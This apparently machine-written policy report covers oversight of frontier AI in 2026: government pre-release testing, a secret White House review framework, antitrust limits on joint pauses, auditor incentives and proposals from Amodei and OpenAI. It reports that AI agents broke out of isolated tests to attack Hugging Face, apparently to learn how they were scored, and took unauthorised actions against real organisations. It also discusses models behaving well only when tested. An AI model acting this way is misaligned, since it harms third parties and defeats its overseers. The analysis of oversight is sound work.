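| Models | Versions with certain safeguards removed | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
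| Safeguards | Prototypes not yet public | Prototypes not yet in use |
| Inside information | Its internal guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models | The design of its safeguards, known weaknesses and the scores its filters gave |
| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact in critical periods |

The testers attack the safeguards, the developer strengthens them, and the testers attack again. AISI started testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through two releases that summer. OpenAI thinks this continuing work can achieve more than a single test before each launch.

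The testers report flaws to the developer, which decides what to do about them. Officials also learn what the model can do, which may help them prepare for similar models from elsewhere. The public learns what the developer or the agency chooses to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on AISI's tests of how well the model follows its developer's intentions and how easily people can monitor it.

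### What the testers changed

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user, and found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it combined expertise in ordinary computer security and AI and found that they could be exploited. Its test attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

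This was a clear success, but it came late. Although CAISI had access to the product before release, it found the flaws while testing the version the public was already using.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI changed its products, the way it enforces its rules and the training of its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system. Developing them set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack worked. At Anthropic, government testers found an attack that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that one method.

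The testers had advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI let AISI see the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws would therefore have been very hard for anyone else to find. This makes them less alarming, but it also suggests that giving testers this kind of access is an efficient way to find flaws.

All of these cases come from the companies' own accounts, and a company can choose which cases to report. The fixes are specific enough to be believable, but neither company describes a release that the testing delayed or stopped. In June 2026, a government finding helped lead Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models worldwide for several weeks, but not through cooperation. US authorities found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models and then imposed the export controls, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani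 outlet relaying the *Financial Times*.

This is roughly what we would expect when developers can withdraw if officials ask for too much, as the investment banks that the SEC supervised could. OpenAI itself proposes that Congress make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, but its proposal would not let CAISI block a release.

### Britain loses early access

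Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a limited group of approved partners. It hadn't let AISI test the model first, although it had given similar American organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies, but OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that week.

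Later that month, new models from OpenAI also looked likely to be withheld from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the American tests were finished. If the report is correct, the US government was discouraging companies from cooperating with an ally. Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

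AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so Britain could do little if a developer withheld one. American tests may catch many of the same problems, but a second team with different skills would probably catch some that the first misses. Britain would also have less time to prepare its hospitals, banks and power grid for what a new model can do.

### The 2026 order and its unpublished framework

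Trump signed an executive order on AI testing on 2 June 2026. The order, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based partly on a classified test. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

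Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft of the order had allowed 90 days. If the review delays the release of a model that would earn $500 million a year, 30 days cost the developer about $41 million and 90 days about $123 million. The shorter period gives developers less reason to decline to take part, but leaves testers less time to find problems.

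The classified test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at helping someone design a dangerous biological virus might not count as covered, though CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements. The order also creates a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse could be one of the most useful parts of the order, because it helps small hospitals and banks that have no contact with an AI developer.

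Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August and briefed companies three days later. The leading developers hadn't seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The administration didn't publish the framework.

Some of the framework's terms leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, which they would keep in high-security environments while limiting access by the developer's own employees. These restrictions could reduce the risk from internal use during the review, but the developer might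 already have used the model internally for months.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones because developers can't withdraw them afterwards. Some open-model developers also disliked the exemption because customers might prefer a closed model that the government seemed to have approved.

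Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that critics on both the left and the right wanted the framework published. The advocacy group ARI argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge instead of national security officials.

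Cooperation may also not be fully voluntary. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. TechTarget adds that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

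Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train its model to do badly on them and escape the review. But that reason doesn't apply to most of the framework. Officials could publish who should submit a model, how long the review takes and who gets early access without revealing any questions.

Secrecy also removes the main pressure that makes a voluntary scheme work, which is the damage to a developer's reputation when customers and journalists know it skipped the review. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but a company that stayed out could say nothing.

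### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how well voluntary disclosure works when the news is bad. In June, the agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in July there was a break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Early May | Agents in tests of an unreleased OpenAI model start leaving notes for one another |
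| June | The Medicare portal access takes place |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| August | OpenAI learns about the Medicare access |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish reports on Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI tells Australia about the Medicare access |

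The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Two OpenAI researchers described the notes from May in a talk that Nolan summarises. The notes were in one of OpenAI's software repositories, so the company had an early sign of trouble for more than ten weeks before it connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI may have been willing to disclose the problem, but it couldn't do so until it noticed it.

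The Hugging Face incident is also a weak test of OpenAI's willingness to report, because the victim had already gone public, and voluntary reporting matters most when the victim hasn't noticed anything. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $50 million in lost business, and getting caught hiding it costs $200 million. A developer that cares only about money will stay silent if the chance of discovery is below 25%. After Hugging Face's announcement, the chance that someone would trace the attack to OpenAI was probably much higher than that.

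OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare access at least two months after it happened. Part of that delay came before OpenAI knew about the access, and part came after. Better monitoring could shorten the first part, and a rule on prompt notification could shorten the second, as the statutory reporting deadlines are meant to do for the incidents they cover. A developer has a fair reason to investigate before it reports, since early accounts are often wrong. But it can send the victim a short warning first and a full explanation later. A government that runs a health system needs the warning quickly so it can check its records.

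OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling them, published reports on the same day as OpenAI, about six weeks after the break-in. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mostly to find out how the test was scored.

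METR must have seen many of the agents' messages and some of their reasoning to reach these conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing embarrassing records. But OpenAI controlled the records, and METR had no legal power to demand the rest. METR described the investigation as "brief" in the title of its report.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can demand more than METR can. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. However, the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices rather than trying to find out why an agent misbehaved. METR could study why, but it couldn't compel anyone to cooperate.

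Governments also have accidents to report. OpenAI says that AISI started a routine cyber evaluation on 25 July and told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the evaluation's scope. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

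This result complicates the case for testing, because testers need models without safeguards to measure what they can do, and those are the most dangerous models to test. A private tester had a similar problem when a mistake in its setup gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. AISI is building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and OpenAI wants clearer procedures for reporting accidents during tests. These are sensible steps that don't require a new law.

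### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Developers could also make agreements with each other. In the race game, both developers would have gained from a joint promise to be careful. The idea became a practical proposal in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, suggest that the essay began a new phase in the debate.

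American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to promise each other that they will hold back products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Such a promise leaves customers with less choice and lets the companies charge more for what they already sell, much as a cartel does. Victims can sue for three times their losses, and the worst violations are crimes. Anthropic's delay of its next model didn't raise this problem because Anthropic decided alone.

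Good intentions alone aren't a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

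The legal risk depends a lot on what the companies agree to do. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Agreement between competitors | Risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn each other about new ways around safeguards | Low | It needn't involve prices or product plans |
| Publish shared methods for testing models | Low if anyone can use them | Customers can compare products more easily |
| Refuse to release a model that fails a shared test | Moderate | The test could keep smaller rivals out |
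| Delay their next models by three months | High | Customers have to wait, and the companies stop competing to be first |

The White House Accord could run into this problem. Its signatories agreed to meet and set standards, and CNA reports that they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Standards for preventing break-ins are probably safe, but a shared limit on how capable a model may be would be much riskier. The president's approval wouldn't protect the signatories. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case against oil companies, that tacit approval by government officials gave no immunity.

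The FTC, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, may be unsympathetic to the companies. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". His warning was about lobbying, but it suggests he would scrutinize a safety agreement among the largest developers.

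A government can allow such agreements in several ways. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it currently intends to challenge it. The review is quick, but it doesn't stop customers or rivals from suing. Congress can also exempt certain kinds of cooperation, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. OpenAI asks for legal certainty on sharing threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. An exemption limited to those subjects would do little harm to competition.

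A joint pause needs more supervision, because the leading developers could use it to protect their profits. One model is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims if officials oversee the work. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Officials could approve a pause for a fixed period, attend the companies' meetings and forbid any discussion of prices. Congress could instead order the pause, and the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

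## Who should check what developers say about their own safety?

A joint pause would work only if someone could confirm that every developer had stopped. Most other safety promises also need checking, and so far developers supply nearly all the evidence about themselves. The people who might check this evidence differ in who appoints them, who pays them, what they can see and what happens when they find a problem.

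| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access | After a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government examiners | The state | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Depends on the agency's powers |
| Private auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A redacted public report; the state may sue |
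| Private auditors in California | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer gets the report |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its board | Its members, or a levy | Set by its rules | Extra tests, fines or suspension |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Open: the developer or donors | Continuing, much like an employee's | Depends on the agreement |
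| Insurers | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | Whatever the insurer demands before offering cover | A higher premium or no cover |

### What happens when a factory pays its own auditor

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Many polluting plants there had to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own state-approved private auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested an alternative.

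The researchers divided 473 plants into two groups at random. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random (back-checks). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut them most.

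Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new system. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the state's pollution regulator could shut them down.

An auditor of AI developers would face similar pressure. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $5 million a year and would normally keep it for another five years, so the contract is worth $25 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor $10 million on average. If getting caught hiding a problem would cost the auditor $60 million in business across all its clients, reporting the problem is in its financial interest only if the chance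 of getting caught is above one in six.

The auditor's chance of being exposed might be 2% if only a disaster or a whistleblower could expose it. The chance might rise to 20%, just enough to deter dishonesty, if a second team regularly repeated part of the auditor's work. Assigning auditors at random would remove the $10 million cost of honesty, because the developer would no longer decide whom to rehire.

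### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a possible move from disclosure to verification, and compares the requirement to the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

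The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the act, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A developer can't promise a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire a more lenient auditor next year. The act also doesn't clearly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, which would give the auditor more business to lose.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but would also make the auditor's work harder to check later.

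The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe its own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the copy it sends to the state is redacted too. The developer could have several of these grounds for redacting a serious weakness in a model's safeguards, so officials might not learn the details.

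A bad report gives the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit, but it doesn't oblige the developer to fix the problem or hold back a model. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and they also apply to a developer that doesn't get an audit at all. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a developer that cared only about money would save at least $1 million by skipping the first one, though the bad publicity would probably deter it.

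The audit covers only the act's section on safety frameworks and public disclosures, although Skadden describes it as covering the act's obligations in general. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in a different section. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure for incidents, but not necessarily whether it had told the state about all of them.

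Congress could override the Illinois audits before they start. *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit*, by Airia, which sells AI management software, describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would override state duties on developers for three years and have state-licensed private organisations do the auditing. The Illinois act would let developers comply through a federal law instead if that law required audits at least roughly as strict.

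### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. Neither requires any developer to have an audit, though CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor can't audit its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for what is being audited.

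Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking one for a year afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor who hopes to work for OpenAI can apply the day after the audit ends, and so has a reason to be lenient.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. But this is a weak substitute for Gujarat's back-checks, because the auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone but the developer, so few people could tell if it was wrong.

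The other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish the criteria for designation by January 2028. A designated organisation can charge the developer it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report yearly to the state on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence.

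An early version of the bill made certification a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Legislators also dropped a planned state commission and the advanced safety standards that an earlier California Assembly analysis describes.

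Developers now have less reason to volunteer for an audit, but also less reason to look for the most lenient auditor. If certification could defeat a $1 billion lawsuit, a developer would pay a great deal for an easy certificate, and victims would suffer if the certificate was wrong. The final version seems better unless a state can make sure its auditors are strict.

### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

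The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every broker-dealer must join, and that industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. By contrast, membership is optional in the trade associations that run most voluntary programmes. FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members, and can fine them or ban them from the business. The SEC must approve its major rules, and members can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

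Several people proposed something similar for AI in 2026. Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and the body would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

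Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes a body called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. A government agency would supervise the FARO, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Until the FARO had set technical standards, developers would hire professional audit firms once a year to check whether the developers had followed their own safety frameworks. Audits of whether the models meet safety standards would come later.

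Google would also restrict these audits. Auditors would see predefined sets of documents, "such as model cards", the descriptions that developers publish with their models. A developer could respond to the findings and plan its fixes before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence.

Giving developers a chance to respond is reasonable, since auditors make mistakes. Confidentiality can help people speak frankly, as it does in INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. But INPO's inspectors watch crews at work, while auditors under Google's plan would have a fixed set of documents, containing mostly what the developer had chosen to write down, and could easily miss a problem that nobody had documented. The plan would also give the public much less information than Illinois does.

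*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a stronger version, in which the body's own staff would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer meant to use them only internally. Staff could order extra tests or stricter monitoring. The supervising agency would handle major violations and could suspend a model or impose large fines.

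Thomas would fund this through a levy on companies that provide computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold much of the budget. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. In his April article he gave every developer a seat, but by July he preferred elected industry members, partly because that would make it harder for one company to push through rules in its own favor.

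Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body. Thomas replies that rivals would want the body to scrutinise each other, and that the supervising agency could step in if it didn't. This is plausible when one developer gains from a rule and another loses. But all developers might gain from weaker testing, and Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, few enough to coordinate. Something similar happened in finance, even with thousands of members. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, Nasdaq dealers were found to have avoided certain prices, which kept customers' trading costs high. The SEC then required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

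The opposite worry is that the government would gradually take over. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts how Congress expanded the SEC's power over self-regulators in 1975, after gaps in their work had become clear. More of their rules and disciplinary actions then needed federal approval or review. People who support a FINRA for AI because it would keep the state out may therefore be disappointed, while those who want strong oversight may be reassured.

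Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC would supervise the White House's version. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build a new agency out of part of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. His full plan needs a statute, which Congress hadn't passed by December 2026.

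### Government examiners

Examiners who work directly for the government don't depend on the developer for their next contract. They can use secret intelligence, and a law could give them access without the developer's consent. The European Commission already has some of these powers, but American testers rely mostly on consent.

The main practical difficulty in the United States is hiring. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a team of 200 would cost about $200 million. The government could afford this, since it is less than a sixth of FINRA's budget, but Congress doesn't normally let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency higher salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but argues that in practice it creates self-regulatory bodies when it wants those features.

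Political pressure is another problem. Since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An administration could tell examiners to go easy on everyone because it favours fast development, or to be hard on a developer it dislikes. An industry body with its own board would be better protected from this, but not completely, because a government agency would still supervise it.

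A small government team could still do a lot of good by repeating a random sample of private auditors' work, which would take far fewer people than examining everything. This approach suits AI better than pollution in some ways. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, so a second team can run the same tests on it months later, although interviews with worried employees are harder to repeat.

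### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded evaluators remain at the developer, unlike an annual auditor, who leaves after examining the records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that these evaluators check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the processes that train them. He compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

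In the summer of 2026, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's software repositories might have found the notes that the company's agents were leaving for one another. The published documents alone couldn't have revealed them. Evaluators could also talk to staff whose warnings executives had dismissed.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has pledged to do the same. Amodei wants governments to require this of the other frontier developers.

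The evaluators' independence depends on the terms of their access. Amodei's list of their duties includes reporting incidents, but it doesn't specify who gets the reports or whether an evaluator can publish one that the developer dislikes. If the developer can veto publication, the public learns little more than it does from the developer's own announcements. If evaluators can publish anything immediately, they might reveal a weakness before the developer can fix it. A reasonable compromise would let the developer remove specific security details and delay publication for a fixed time, but not change the conclusions.

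A developer that ends an evaluator's access should also have to explain why publicly. A bank supervisor can return after criticising a bank because the law gives it that right, but an evaluator invited by Anthropic or OpenAI has only the developer's permission. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may make friends there and want jobs, so governments that require embedded evaluators should probably rotate them and restrict job offers.

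### When an insurer is a good inspector

An insurer has a better incentive to check a developer's safety carefully than an auditor whom the developer pays to reassure others, because the insurer may have to pay a claim if it misses a problem. This disciplines a developer only if the developer needs the insurance and the insurer bears a large part of the possible loss, can tell careful developers from careless ones, and charges them different prices.

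Suppose a policy pays out $500 million. A careful developer has a 1% chance of causing such a loss in a given year, and a careless one has a 3% chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs, fair premiums would be $5 million and $15 million, so the careless developer could save $10 million a year in premiums by becoming careful. But if the insurer couldn't tell them apart and had equal numbers of each, it would charge each of them $10 million, and neither would save on premiums by being careful.

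Insurers struggled with this problem in cybersecurity. Thomas writes that companies' data was proprietary, hard to interpret and quickly out of date. After decades of failure, insurers reduced risk in recent years, mostly by making customers adopt well-known precautions such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer could similarly require developers to isolate their tests from the internet, which might have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026. Judging whether a new model was trustworthy would be much harder.

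Insurers also cover too little of the loss from a catastrophe to insist on expensive safeguards. American nuclear plants have long dealt with insurers, yet Thomas reports that private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft.

The nuclear insurer that reads INPO's inspection reports is a more promising model. It can base premiums on what expert inspectors find, so it doesn't need to discover every danger itself. An AI insurer could do the same with an independent auditor's report, as long as the auditor had no reason to please the developer.

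### Few proposals use the lessons from Gujarat

The remedies tested in Gujarat were simple, but most of the laws and proposals for AI leave them out.

| Arrangement | Does someone else choose the checker? | Does the money avoid passing directly from developer to checker? | Does anyone routinely repeat a sample of the work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | No | No | No |
| California | No | No | No, but the state can investigate complaints |
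| Google's FARO, at first | No | No | Not specified |
| Thomas's industry body | Yes, its own staff | Yes | Partly; the supervisor can examine the body |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Not settled | No |

None of them assigns auditors at random. The White House Accord doesn't either, since its signatories pick their own auditors. Illinois could fix this fairly easily by having developers pay the same fees into a state fund and drawing each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. A developer could object to a firm that also worked for a rival, but it couldn't keep objecting until it got the firm it wanted.

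There may not be enough qualified auditors yet for a lottery to make assignments hard to predict. With only two firms on the list, a developer would have a good idea which one would audit it. Even then, the developer couldn't reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. Back-checks would need fewer firms, so the state could start with them.

### Can an audit find the dangers that matter?

Even an honest auditor will miss problems it doesn't know how to look for. The Illinois audit and Google's early audits mainly check whether a developer followed its own plan. Harrow, the imaginary developer, would pass because it ran its test and obeyed its own threshold for biological danger. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether that threshold was too high.

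Audits of procedure are still useful because they can show that a developer skipped a promised test, left its model weights poorly protected or didn't read its own monitoring alerts. Many of the failures of 2026 involved ordinary problems such as badly isolated tests. But the Kemeny Commission's criticism of nuclear regulation applies too, because people who work hard to pass an audit may come to treat passing it as proof of safety.

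For some dangerous capabilities, testers can measure how often a model succeeds, for example at breaking into a practice network or helping a novice plan a laboratory procedure. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, since someone with more time or better tools might get the same model to succeed.

Testing whether a model will behave well is much harder. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 times under those conditions. If people have ten million conversations with it a day, that still allows up to 10,000 bad ones daily. To bring the limit down to one a day, the tester would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

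Testing a model to check its developer's safety claims assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Evaluators who can study how the developer trained the model have a better chance of detecting it, because they may find that training rewarded cheating or deception. No method yet lets an auditor certify a powerful model as trustworthy the way an accountant certifies a set of accounts.

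A developer that releases a major model every three months could release three more before its next annual audit, and it would have used each one internally first. Evaluators embedded at the developer, or tests before each important step in training, fit this pace better than annual audits.

Auditors should report what they couldn't establish as well as what they found. California's register will require them to describe anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. But the law doesn't require them to give that description to anyone except the developer.

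## Who should set the limits and be able to stop a model?

Bad audit results change little unless someone can act on them. In the United States, developers decide whether to hold back a model, and as of December 2026 Congress hasn't given any agency a general power to overrule them. Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to create that power. OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits with each other, Meta rejects government review before release, and the Trump administration prefers to let companies regulate themselves.

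### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei published his plan on 30 November as an outline for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they sell. According to InfoCom, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the most advanced models, and the government could block training or release under certain conditions. Every frontier developer would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

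The plan also includes a speed limit. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An authorised body could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's Turkish article *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

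He worries that each model could help build its successor faster than the last. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could build in a year if it started each one only after the wait.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 15 days | 24.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The faster AI research becomes, the more the wait slows it down. With a 90-day wait, a developer could build at most about four generations of models a year, however good its AI was at research. But the table exaggerates the effect, because a developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. It could also make many small improvements, none of which would count as a much more capable model. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed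 wait is too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

Amodei would also let the government stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match. This may be the most powerful part of his plan, and it is the hardest to apply because someone would have to measure both capabilities and safeguards.

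Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that Anthropic favoured transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to go much further and let an agency like the FAA block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Regulators still know less than developers, so his old argument remains one of the better objections to his new plan.

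Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress, and it is much narrower than the essay. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

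### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people may be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly with human values. They therefore want to limit how much smarter than people AI can become. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

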